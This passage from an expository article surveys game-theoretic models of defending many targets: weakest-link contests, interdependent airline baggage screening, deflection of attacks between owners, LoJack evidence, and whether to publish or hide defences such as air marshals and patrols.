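| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99995 | 9.9 | 9,878 |

Defending ten times as many targets takes more than ten times as much hardening, because each one has to be safer. These figures assume that the attacker attacks every target with equal force, which may not be the best plan.

### Fighting on every front

In *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007), the attacker and defender each choose how much effort to put into each target without seeing the other's choice. The defender gains v_D if every target holds, and the attacker gains v_A if at least one falls. Each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total effort spent there, a rule called the lottery form. Each side's effort reduces its payoff whether it wins or loses.

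If v_D is at least (n − 1) times v_A, both sides spread their effort evenly over all the targets, and the defender holds each one with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D). The defender's expected gain, after paying for its effort, is

[v_D/(v_A + v_D)]^(n+1) × [v_D − (n − 1)v_A].

Each extra target reduces both factors, and the second reaches zero when v_D = (n − 1)v_A. Suppose success is worth $100 million to the defender and $10 million to the attacker:

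| Number of targets | Chance that the defender makes no effort (%) | Chance that all targets hold (%) | Defender's average spending ($m) | Defender's average net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 91 | 8.3 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 83 | 15.0 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 62 | 28.2 | 33.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 39 | 35.0 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 35 | 35.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 47 | 19 | 18.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 4 | 3.7 | 0 |

With more than 11 targets, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort. Defending only some of the targets would be useless, because the attacker attacks them all and would take the undefended ones. If the defender always fought, the attacker would try hard enough to leave it worse off than if it had surrendered. But if the defender never fought, the attacker would make only a token effort, and the defender would then gain by fighting. In equilibrium the defender fights with probability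 v_D/[(n − 1)v_A] and on average does no better than if it surrendered.

When the defender does fight for 100 targets, it puts in 99 times as much effort as the attacker at each one. It holds each target with probability 99 per cent and all 100 with probability 37 per cent, as in the first table.

An advantage at each target raises the number of targets at which the defender's net gain reaches zero. If a unit of defence counted for as much as ten units of attack, that number would be 101 instead of 11. Clark and Konrad conclude that with enough targets, the defender gains nothing even if it has an advantage at every one.

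This conclusion depends on v_D staying the same as the number of targets grows. If each extra target instead added $100 million to the system's value, while the attacker's prize stayed at $10 million, a defender with 100 targets would hold them all about 90 per cent of the time. Clark and Konrad's result is therefore most worrying for systems that gain entry points without gaining much value, or whose value to the attacker also grows.

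### Why an attacker may strike only one target

The attacker behaves very differently under the auction form, in which the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one target. It chooses both the target and the amount of force at random. The defender protects either every target or none.

As in the Blotto game, the defender has to randomise. But it can draw one random amount and put that amount on every target, which uses no more resources on average than drawing a separate amount for each. Attacking a second target then doesn't help the attacker, because the smaller of its two forces can succeed only if the larger one does, and one breach is enough to win.

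Suppose an attacker has ten units of force to use against four targets. Under the lottery form, with ten units defending each target, a single strike of ten units wins half the time. Four strikes of 2.5 units win 59 per cent of the time, because each gives the attacker another independent chance. Under the auction form, suppose the defender draws one amount uniformly at random between 0 and 20 and puts that amount on every target. A single strike of ten units still wins half the time, but four strikes of 2.5 units win only 12.5 per cent of the time.

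The attacker has to choose its target at random, since the defender could otherwise concentrate on the most likely one. Even a tiny force would take an unprotected target, so the defender has to cover all of them.

This shows how much the opening arithmetic depends on the targets being independent. If all 100 targets held or fell together, a 99 per cent chance of holding one would mean a 99 per cent chance of holding them all. The defender in the auction game deliberately links the targets in this way by using the same amount at each one.

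A defender with few targets does better under the auction form. If v_D is at least n times v_A, the attacker strikes with probability nv_A/v_D, and the defender's net gain is v_D − nv_A. In the $100 million example with five targets, there is no attack half the time, and the defender's net gain is $50 million, compared with $33.9 million under the other form. With many targets, the two forms give almost the same result. The defender's net gain reaches zero at ten targets instead of 11, and with 100 targets the defender gives up about 90 per cent of the time under either form.

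### How much does chance decide?

Both forms are special cases of one formula, in which a defender who allocates x resources against an attacker's y holds the target with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The lottery form has r = 1. As r increases, chance matters less and the formula approaches the auction form. In their survey, Kovenock and Roberson recommend the auction form for conflicts in which luck plays little part.

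The auction form is less extreme than it looks. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, point out that a single contest with r above 2 has equilibria that give both sides the same payoffs as the auction form. Models in which neither side randomises need a lot of noise, and more as the number of contests grows. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026) proves that an equilibrium without randomisation exists if r is no greater than 2/(n + 1), however unequal the two sides are. With 100 contests that limit is about 0.02, at which a side that doubles its effort in an even contest raises its chance of winning only from 50 to 50.3 per cent.

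So far both sides could save money by fighting less. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a version in which each side has a fixed budget, needs to keep to it only on average, and gains nothing by saving. The larger force again wins each target. With a budget of X against the attacker's Y, the defender holds everything with probability

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
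- 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

With n targets, the defender does as well as it would against an attacker with n times the budget in an ordinary contest, where each target counts separately. To hold all of 100 targets half the time, it needs 100 times the attacker's budget. To hold them all 95 per cent of the time, it needs 1,000 times the attacker's budget, or 10,000 times if there are 1,000 targets. The defender is at this disadvantage because it has to spread its budget over every target, while the attacker strikes only one and can use its whole budget there.

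### Systems with spare parts

Kovenock and Roberson also analyse systems that combine chains (series systems) with groups of spares (parallel systems). The defender must keep every chain and every group working, and each contest takes the auction form.

A measure of exposure then replaces the number of targets, n. Each target in a chain adds 1 to the exposure, and a group of m spares as a whole adds 1/m. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of a system with three chains of two targets each and two groups of five spares. It has 16 targets, but its exposure is 6 + 2/5, or 6.4.

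If success is again worth $100 million to the defender and $10 million to the attacker, the defender's net gain from this system is $36 million. The attacker strikes each chain with probability 20 per cent and each group of spares with probability 2 per cent, and stays away the rest of the time. It hits one target in a chain but has to hit all five in a group. The defender protects at most one target in each group, chosen at random, so the attacker cannot tell which of the five, if any, is protected.

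If all 16 targets were essential, the defender would have a net gain of zero and would leave the system undefended 37.5 per cent of the time. Spares therefore help a great deal, although the model leaves out the cost of building them. It also assumes that the attacker pays for force at each spare separately, which would not be true if one method of attack disabled them all.

### Attackers with a better weapon

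In Arce and colleagues' model, a terrorist group can buy conventional force in any amount or send suicide attackers, who each cost a fixed sum and deliver more force for the money. The same mathematics applies to any weapon that comes in whole units.

Suppose the defender has five targets, and the attacker can buy a weapon for $4 million that does as much as $6 million of conventional force. An attacker willing to spend up to $10 million could buy two weapons and $2 million of conventional force, together equivalent to $14 million of conventional force. The weapon raises the chance of an attack from 50 to 70 per cent and reduces the defender's net gain from $50 million to $30 million. The attacker still strikes at most one target. It uses the new weapon in 71 per cent of its attacks and only conventional force in the rest, so the defender cannot predict the method either.

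Arce and colleagues use the model to question the common view that more frequent and larger attacks are a sign of desperation. In their model, this can be true of a group that starts with an advantage over the government, after accounting for the number of targets. If a group starts at a disadvantage, more attacks mean it has become stronger.

### Four targets in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the lottery and auction forms on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four targets. The defender won 200 tokens if all four held. If at least one fell, the attacker won 40 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Both players lost whatever they had spent.

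Half the students played under each form. Each student played 20 rounds with the low prize for the attacker and 20 with the high one, changed roles halfway through each set, and faced a randomly chosen opponent in every round. Students earned $25 on average, including a fixed $20 for taking part.

| Form and attacker's prize | Attacker's tokens per target: predicted / observed | Defender's tokens per target: predicted / observed | Attacker's win rate (%): predicted / observed |
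|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 52 / 51 |
| Lottery, 80 | 5.3 / 7.8 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 74 / 68 |
| Auction, 40 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 40 / 33 |
| Auction, 80 | 6.3 / 7.7 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 69 / 68 |

The win rates were fairly close to the predictions, although both sides spent too much, as people usually do in contest experiments. Under the lottery form, defenders should have spent less when the attacker's prize rose to 80, but they did not. They lost an average of 14 tokens a round but would have lost nothing by giving up.

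The theory was much less successful at predicting how attackers would spread their tokens under the lottery form:

| Form and attacker's prize | No target (%) | One target (%) | Two or three targets (%) | All four targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 10 | 44 | 22 | 24 |
| Lottery, 80 | 5 | 46 | 17 | 32 |
| Auction, 40 | 28 | 61 | 5 | 6 |
| Auction, 80 | 11 | 70 | 7 | 12 |

Under the auction form, attackers hit at most one target in more than 80 per cent of rounds, as predicted. Under the lottery form, they should have attacked all four targets equally, but they hit exactly one in about 45 per cent of rounds. (The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the auction figure includes rounds without an attack. The corresponding lottery figures are 54 per cent with the low prize and 51 per cent with the high one.)

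Defenders came closer to the theory. They covered all four targets in at least 84 per cent of rounds, except under the auction form with the high prize. There they covered all four in 62 per cent of rounds and none in 30 per cent, where the theory predicted 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers concentrated on one target because they needed only one success. They acknowledge that this simple habit could also explain why behaviour under the auction form fitted the theory so well. The auction results are therefore weak evidence that the students had worked out the equilibrium.

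It is also unclear how much the habit reduced their earnings. Kovenock and colleagues paired attackers' choices with randomly drawn defenders' choices, leaving out attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount. With the low prize, attacks on one target earned an average of 3.8 tokens and attacks on all four earned 6.7. With the high prize, the averages were 23.4 and 29.5. When they included the heavy spenders, the difference almost disappeared. An earlier version of the paper, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010), controlled for total spending and found that attacks on all four targets earned the most.

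### When a defender can afford to lose one

Some systems are weakest-link systems for physical reasons. A break anywhere in a pipeline without a bypass stops the flow, and an intruder who gets past one weak computer may be able to reach the whole network. Secrets are similar, since a leak from any office that holds a document is enough to expose it.

In other cases, politics makes separate targets behave like a chain. Arce and colleagues argue that the public often judges a government by whether it stops every attack. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel, it told her, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce and colleagues also cite Gassebner and others, who found that a terrorist attack, especially a severe one, makes a change of cabinet more likely.

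Many collections of targets can survive some breaches. If burglars try 1,000 shops that each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping them out, they will almost certainly get into at least one, but the expected number of burglaries is only ten. A chain that owns these shops and can bear up to 15 burglaries will stay within that limit about 95 per cent of the time. When each target counts separately in Paarporn and Marden's game, a defender with the same budget as the attacker keeps half the total value, however many targets there are. If the defender had to hold every one of 100 targets, it would succeed only 0.5 per cent of the time.

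Other systems need only some of their parts to hold. Paarporn and Marden give the example of a network that works as long as one route stays open. Suppose there are three separate routes with four points on each, and each point holds independently with probability 90 per cent. All 12 points hold only 28 per cent of the time, but at least one route stays open 96 per cent of the time.

A defender can therefore sometimes escape the weakest-link problem by changing the system instead of hardening it further. An engineer can add a second route, and a company can divide its network so that a breach in one office does not expose the others. Arce and colleagues advise governments to play down the importance of any single attack and continue everyday life, as they say European governments often do. This advice works only if one successful attack does limited damage. If a single stolen virus sample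 could start an epidemic, every laboratory that keeps the virus must prevent theft, regardless of what the government tells the public.

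## Defenders who decide separately

Most targets have different owners, who each decide how much to spend on protection. The shops on a street, for example, each buy their own locks and sprinklers, and each shop's choice affects the others. Good locks on one shop may deflect a burglar to the next, and this deflection leads owners to spend too much on protection. A fire in a shop without sprinklers may spread next door, and this contagion leads owners to spend too little.

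### Pushing the attack onto a neighbour

Bier compares a central defender, who bears the losses at every target, with separate defenders who each bear the losses at only one. The separate defenders spend more, and attacks on them succeed less often, but their combined cost, including the spending, is higher. When one owner hardens a target, an attack on the others becomes more likely, so they harden theirs too. Bier calls this a "security race". It can happen even if the owners wish each other no harm, as long as they care less about their neighbours' losses than about their own.

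The earlier illustration, in which v is $1 billion and c is $1 million, shows how expensive the race can become. Suppose now that each of the N targets has its own owner, and that the attacker's value for each target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the other targets all have success probability p, an owner who lowers theirs to pᵢ faces an attack with probability

qᵢ = (pᵢ/p)^(N−1)/N.

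With ten targets, if an attack on one owner's target is 10 per cent less likely to succeed than an attack on any of the others, that owner's chance of being attacked falls from 10 per cent to 3.9 per cent. Each owner therefore spends x = ln(v/c), or 6.9 units, regardless of the number of targets. A central defender would stop at ln(v/cN).

| Number of targets | Central defender's spending ($m) | Central defender's total cost ($m) | Separate owners' spending ($m) | Separate owners' total cost ($m) |
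|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 56 | 69 | 70 |
| 100 | 230 | 330 | 691 | 692 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 6,908 | 6,909 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 69,078 | 69,079 |

With 10,000 targets, the owners together spend $69 billion to avoid a single loss of $1 billion. No owner can safely stop spending while the others continue, because the attacker would then choose the unprotected target 99.9 per cent of the time. An owner gains from a little more hardening mainly because it sends the attacker to other targets. This accounts for nine-tenths of the gain with ten targets and almost all of it with 10,000.

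Bier finds that private spending can grow without bound in this way, even though the best total is zero, but it does not always do so. In the illustration, the attacker's values have an upper limit, so when there are many targets, several are close to that limit and a small difference in protection determines which one is attacked. If the attacker had a few strong favourites instead, slightly better protection would seldom change its choice, and the owners would stop spending once there were enough of them.

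Bier suggests that security measures at the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. Bier also gives the example of a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is affordable only for buildings of more than 100 storeys. If attackers moved to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the protected buildings would gain a great deal, but the public would gain almost nothing.

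### Protection that thieves cannot see

*Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) compares protection that attackers can see with protection that they can't. If attackers can see how well each target is protected, they move their effort to weaker targets. If they know only the average level of protection, they have no reason to prefer one target to another. Hidden protection can still discourage them from attacking at all, which benefits everyone. But an owner who pays for it gets only a small part of that benefit, and so buys too little.

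The best-known evidence comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars and police switch on after a theft. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the economists Ayres and Levitt studied its effect on car theft in American cities. Thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack, so installing it did not make any particular car less likely to be stolen.

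*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a study found every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Owners recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and the average loss from a theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. Even so, owners and their insurers received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, an extra LoJack was worth up to 15 times what it cost society.

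In Mexico, the same device was effectively visible, because from 2001 Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised this heavily. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to estimate that theft risk fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, so deflection offset 18 per cent of the gain.

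Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves turned to other car models, perhaps because they wanted parts for particular cars. The estimates compare thefts before and after LoJack arrived, and would be wrong if local trends failed to capture some other change at the same time. They suggest that deflection can be partial, unlike in models where the attacker always strikes somewhere.

### Bags from another airline

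In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), terrorists had checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection because staff at each airport assumed that somebody had inspected it in Malta.

This is a case of interdependent security, where one party's risk depends on whether others protect themselves. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) model two identical airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs c and makes those bags safe, but neither airline screens bags transferred from the other. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of losing a plane to one of its own bags. There is also a probability q that a bag it transfers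 destroys one of the other airline's planes. (Kunreuther and Heal also describe q as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag it has already accepted, but their calculations use q as the overall probability of this loss.) A disaster costs L, and a second bomb would add nothing to the loss.

In their example, p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95. The expected cost to one airline is:

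| Its choice | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 95 | 295 |
| Do not screen | 100 | 280 |

An airline saves 5 by screening if its partner also screens, but is 15 worse off if its partner does not. In the second case, screening still costs 95 but lowers the expected loss only from 280 to 200. The benefit is smaller because screening an airline's own bags does not save a plane that a partner's bag would have destroyed anyway.

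The game therefore has two equilibria. Either both airlines screen at a cost of 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. Both equilibria exist whenever

pL(1 − q) < c < pL,

which here means a cost between 80 and 100. (The 2002 working paper prints the two ends of this range in reverse.) Below 80, both airlines screen whatever the other does. Between 100 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if they did, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

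### From two airlines to many

Now suppose there are n airlines, and a transferred bag is equally likely to go to any of the others. If none of the others screens, the expected loss from their bags to an airline that does is

X = L × {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n−1)}.

As n grows, X approaches L(1 − e^(−q)). An airline will screen alone only if c is less than p(L − X). With ten airlines and the same numbers, X is about 183, so the most an airline would pay to screen alone is 81.7. (The working paper gives X as 18.4, which is roughly p times the correct figure.)

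Adding airlines slightly weakens contagion because each bag can destroy only one plane. Computer networks are different, since a virus on one machine can infect all the others. Kunreuther and Heal replace X with L × [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)], which approaches the whole of L. The most that one party would pay to protect itself when nobody else does is then:

| Number of airlines or computers | Airline | Computer owner |
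|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 81.8 | 0.002 |

Buying protection is almost worthless to an owner on a large network where nobody else has it. Universal protection is still an equilibrium if protection costs less than 100, but the owners have to find a way to reach it. The calculation assumes that every unprotected machine is equally dangerous to every other, however large the network becomes.

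### Who has to move first

Sometimes a few parties can lead the rest to invest in security by investing themselves. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines. Screening costs airlines 1 and 2 85 each, and each faces an expected loss of 100 from its own bags. Airline 3 transfers a much larger number of dangerous bags than either of them. If nobody screens, screening is worth at most 71.25 to each of airlines 1 and 2, so they don't screen.

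If airline 3 starts screening, that limit rises to 90 by Heal and Kunreuther's calculation, or to 95 if the other two still divide their transfers equally. Both figures exceed 85, so airlines 1 and 2 screen too. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. The change can also spread one airline at a time, which they call cascading. For example, if airline 2's cost were 97, it would screen only after airline 1 had followed airline 3, because dangerous transfers would remain until then.

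Something outside the game, such as a subsidy, has to induce airline 3 to screen. The subsidy can be temporary if airline 3 would want to screen once the others did. Otherwise the subsidy has to continue.

A minimum critical coalition is a group whose adoption of protection leads everyone else to follow, and that contains no smaller group with the same effect. Whether a group can tip the rest depends on how much danger it removes and how close the others are to buying protection. If each party's risk falls equally on all the others, the coalition consists of the parties that impose the greatest total risk. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper shows that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest to persuade.

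*Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, by Kearns and Ortiz, simulates tipping with 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002. Kearns and Ortiz used passengers' transfers between 122 airlines to estimate how often bags passed from one airline to another. In the simulation, the smaller airlines soon chose full screening, while the 13 largest chose none because they received so many transfers. When Kearns and Ortiz made the three largest screen, all the others followed.

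The reservation data don't include the cost of screening or the chance that an airline's own bags would cause a disaster, so Kearns and Ortiz assumed values for both. They set the cost at 0.9 per cent of the loss from a disaster and the chance at 1 per cent. With those figures, an airline screens only if the risk from transfers is below 10 per cent. The simulation therefore shows that a real pattern of transfers can produce tipping, but it can't show that three airlines would have been enough in practice.

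### When does deflection outweigh contagion?

Deflection and contagion can occur together. A firm that secures its network may divert hackers to its supplier, but it also becomes less likely to pass an infection on to that supplier. Whether the supplier gains or loses depends on how strongly attackers respond to protection and how easily a breach spreads.

Suppose two equally protected firms face one attack, which is equally likely to fall on either. A successful attack on one spreads to the other with probability t. When one firm lowers its success probability by 1 per cent, its chance of being attacked falls by e per cent. A small improvement at that firm helps its neighbour if

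t > e/(1 + e),

and harms it if t is smaller. If attackers cannot see the protection, e is zero, so any contagion at all makes the improvement good for the neighbour. If e is 1, as when the attacker's values are uniformly distributed, a breach must spread more than half the time. If e is 9, it must spread more than 90 per cent of the time.

The formula keeps the number of attacks fixed. Lakdawalla and Zanjani also consider that protecting a target can leave attackers with fewer resources, which benefits its neighbours. They call this change in resources a wealth effect, and the deflection of attackers' effort to other targets a substitution effect. Protecting one target harms the others if the substitution effect is larger.

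Lakdawalla and Zanjani expect this to be the usual case for visible protection against global terrorist groups, whose funding depends more on sponsors and political grievances than on how well their targets are protected. Protection might even raise that funding if sponsors took it as a sign that an earlier attack had caused fear.

Deflection can also help correct the underspending that contagion causes. Heal and Kunreuther consider terrorists who avoid airlines with good screening. Each airline that starts to screen makes the unscreened airlines more likely targets, which gives them another reason to start screening. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that tipping should be easier than when the risks are fixed, provided the total danger from transfers still falls as more airlines screen.

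### Taxes and rules

A tax on airlines that do not screen can remove the bad equilibrium in the baggage game. It has to make screening worthwhile even for an airline whose partner does not screen, so it must exceed c − pL(1 − q), or 15 in the two-airline example. Once both airlines screen, neither pays it. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but the government would have to pay it.

A legal requirement to screen has the same effect, and Congress imposed one after September 11. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have done this earlier by having its members refuse bags from airlines that did not screen. An airline can also protect itself by screening the bags it receives, but Heal and Kunreuther believed that only Israel's El Al did so at the time.

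Minimum standards don't stop owners from overspending to deflect attacks. A tax or ceiling on protection might, but Lakdawalla and Zanjani doubt that a government could define what to restrict. A firm can protect itself by hiring guards, moving out of the city centre or checking its employees' backgrounds. Some of these measures also have other uses. For example, a dog trained to find bombs may also find drugs.

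### What insurance can do

Ordinary insurance policies do not reward an airline for making others safer, because each insurer pays only for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. In the baggage example, when one airline starts screening alone, its own expected loss falls by 80 and its partner's falls by 180. Its insurer could offer a discount of up to 80, which is less than the cost of screening. An insurer that covered both airlines could offer up to 260. Kunreuther and Heal therefore think that a monopoly insurer or a public scheme would do better than competing insurers.

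Lakdawalla and Zanjani propose subsidised insurance for the opposite problem, in which owners take too many precautions. Insurers usually worry that clients with good cover will take fewer precautions, a problem known as moral hazard. But if precautions mainly push attacks onto others, the government wants owners to take fewer. In their model, a small subsidy is then always worthwhile, because it reduces a harm that owners ignore, while the loss from distorting the insurance market is negligible.

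The subsidy works only if more insurance leads people to protect themselves less. It could also fail if attackers always struck the least protected target, because each owner would then have a strong reason to stay slightly better protected than the others, however much insurance cost. Where contagion is the larger problem, the same subsidy would discourage protection that neighbours need. Bier cites Lakdawalla and Zanjani as showing how insurance can coordinate defenders who are tempted to free ride, but their paper is mainly about defenders who protect themselves too much.

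### Who should pay for the damage?

Courts could make an airline that failed to screen its bags pay for the damage they did to others. In theory this would give the airline the right incentive, but investigators may be unable to tell whose bag destroyed a plane. Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection. They also cite an American ruling that somebody who negligently starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the first building, but not to the owners of buildings it then spreads to.

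Liability fits deflection even less well, because the owner who causes the harm does so by taking precautions. In their model of terrorism liability, Lakdawalla and Talley find that the best rule often requires unlikely defendants to pay unlikely plaintiffs. They think such a rule would be too hard for courts to introduce, and prefer a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets, with direct compensation for victims.

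### Central protection and the people it attracts

A central defender who counts everyone's losses can deal with both deflection and contagion, but Bier doubts that governments always act this way. An aviation agency may ignore the risk it shifts onto railways. Members of Congress seek money for their own states, and companies lobby for public protection they would not buy themselves.

Public protection can also change what owners spend. In Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, if police patrols replace private guards, owners spend less and deflect fewer attacks onto other targets. If the patrols make private guards more effective, owners may hire more of them and deflect more attacks, which strengthens the case for subsidising insurance.

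People may also move towards the places a government protects. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, compare this to traffic congestion. When a government widens a road, more drivers use it, and the time saved may disappear. Similarly, more people move to a safer city, which makes it a more attractive target.

Suppose that living in a city is worth $100 a year more than living elsewhere, and that each resident's expected yearly loss from terrorism is $10 for every million people who live there. People move in until the population reaches 10 million, when the expected loss cancels the advantage. If better policing halves the risk at any given population, the city grows to 20 million, at which point each resident again expects to lose $100 and no one is better off than before.

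This extreme result requires people to be alike and free to move. Bier considers the assumptions of Keohane and Zeckhauser's model idealised, but thinks a weaker version of the effect could still reduce the benefits of public protection.

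## When to publish defences and when to hide them

After allocating protection among its targets, a defender must decide how much of the plan to reveal. In the model of Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, the defender prefers its allocation to be public, even though seeing the defences would seem to help the attacker.

### The case for openness

A defender who moves first in public, as in Zhuang and Bier's model, does at least as well as one who keeps its allocation secret, because it can always choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret. Bier adds that visibly protecting the most valuable targets can steer the attacker towards less damaging ones.

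The two railway stations from the earlier example show where the gain comes from. Losing either would cost $100 million, and an attack on the south station had an 80 per cent chance of success. Even if hardening were free, the defender would do best to stop hardening the north station once an attack there had a 40 per cent chance of success, which left an expected loss of $70 million.

If the defences were secret, the defender could not stick to that plan. The attacker would no longer react to the actual protection, so the defender would gain by making the north station perfectly safe. An attacker who worked this out would always attack the south station, and the expected loss would be $80 million.

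Much depends on whether the attacker can infer the secret defence. An attacker that ignored protection and followed its own preferences would choose the north station half the time, and secretly protecting that station would cut the expected loss to $40 million. Some models of secrecy assume such an attacker. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) criticise a 2005 study of ballistic missile deployment in which the attacker does not even know what options a secretive defender has.

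Most of the benefit of visible protection may come from sending attackers elsewhere. *The positive force of deterrence* uses a game-theoretic model to estimate that this effect can multiply the value of a security measure by ten or more, even if the measure performs poorly. In computer security, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, find that owners of well-protected systems can deter attackers by advertising that protection, because attackers who want money tend to prefer easier targets. This kind of deterrence helps the owner of the protected target more than it helps the owners of other targets.

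Publishing defences also makes sense only if they are sensibly allocated. Bier notes that a defender who has protected minor sites and left valuable ones exposed may do better to hide the allocation. Publicity makes little difference to an attacker who has already chosen a target. *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from a case study of maritime facilities that uses invented data.

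### One marshal and two flights

The argument for publishing defences assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as it likes. But air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some passenger flights, can only be assigned in whole numbers.

Suppose one marshal is available for two flights, worth 10 and 5 to both sides. An attack fails if the marshal is aboard and succeeds otherwise. The defender can assign the marshal openly or choose the flight at random and hide the choice.

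| Plan | Attacker's expected gain, first flight | Attacker's expected gain, second flight | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible marshal on the second flight | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Visible marshal on the first flight | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden draw, first flight half the time | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Hidden draw, first flight two-thirds of the time | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Hidden draw, first flight three-quarters of the time | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

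The best plan puts the marshal on the first flight with probability 2/3. This is the same levelling as before, applied to probabilities instead of money. Any visible assignment does worse, because the attacker can see which flight is unprotected.

If the defender could divide the protection, hiding it might do harm. Suppose the defender has one unit of hardening, and x units on a flight cut an attack's probability of success to e^(−2x). The expected loss is 2.60 if the defender openly divides the unit between the flights, but 3.78 if it puts the whole unit on one flight at random and hides the choice. Dividing works better because the first part of the unit reduces the probability of success more than the last. Bier similarly argues that if marshals were divisible and had diminishing returns, it might be better to put a fraction of one on every flight. With enough marshals for every flight,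 visible weapons might deter attackers better than plain clothes.

Secrecy can also reduce the number of defences needed for deterrence, an idea that Dighe, Zhuang and Bier have studied. If the attacker's opportunity cost, K, is 4, one hidden marshal is enough to deter an attack on either of the two flights, because the attacker's expected gain from each is at most 3.33. The defender would need two visible marshals. For 100 flights worth 10 each, the defender would need 60 hidden marshals or 100 visible ones. The attacker must believe that the 60 exist, so the defender should publish their number and conceal only which flights they are on.

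### Publishing the odds

The defender of the two flights can also announce the probability of 2/3. An attacker who knows it still cannot do better than 3.33, as long as each day's draw stays secret. The defender keeps the advantage of moving first because it commits to the odds publicly and the attacker responds to them.

This is a Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before another. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, give the standard definition. The defender has m guards or patrols for n targets and chooses a probability cᵢ of covering each target, where the probabilities add up to no more than m. If the attacker gains Bᵢ from an uncovered target and Aᵢ, a smaller or negative amount, from a covered one, its expected gain from target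 *i* is

cᵢAᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Bᵢ.

The attacker strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker and breaks ties in the defender's favour. To find the best coverage probabilities, a computer can take each target in turn and calculate which coverage serves the defender best while still making that target the attacker's choice. It then keeps the best of these results. Working with probabilities also greatly reduces the calculation, because there are about 17 trillion ways to put ten marshals on 100 flights but only 100 coverage probabilities.

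Choosing coverage probabilities under the wrong assumptions about the attacker can lead to large losses. Qian and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard, in which the standard solution covers the first target 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The defender gains 1 by stopping an attack on either target and loses 1 if an attack on the second succeeds. The attacker expects the same gain from each, so the solution assumes that it will strike the second, where the defender's expected gain is 0.2. A cautious attacker prefers the first, which offers a smaller prize but a better chance of success. If the defender loses 100 when an attack on the first target succeeds, its expected loss is 59.6. Always covering the first target would have limited the loss to 1. Qian and colleagues also show that the attacker's attitude to risk makes no difference in a zero-sum game.

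### Hiding the number of guards

A defender can also hide how much protection it has. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station with three districts, worth 12, 12 and 2 to the attacker. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. If the attacker always knows the number, the police lose 6 on a day with one patrol and 1.5 on a day with two.

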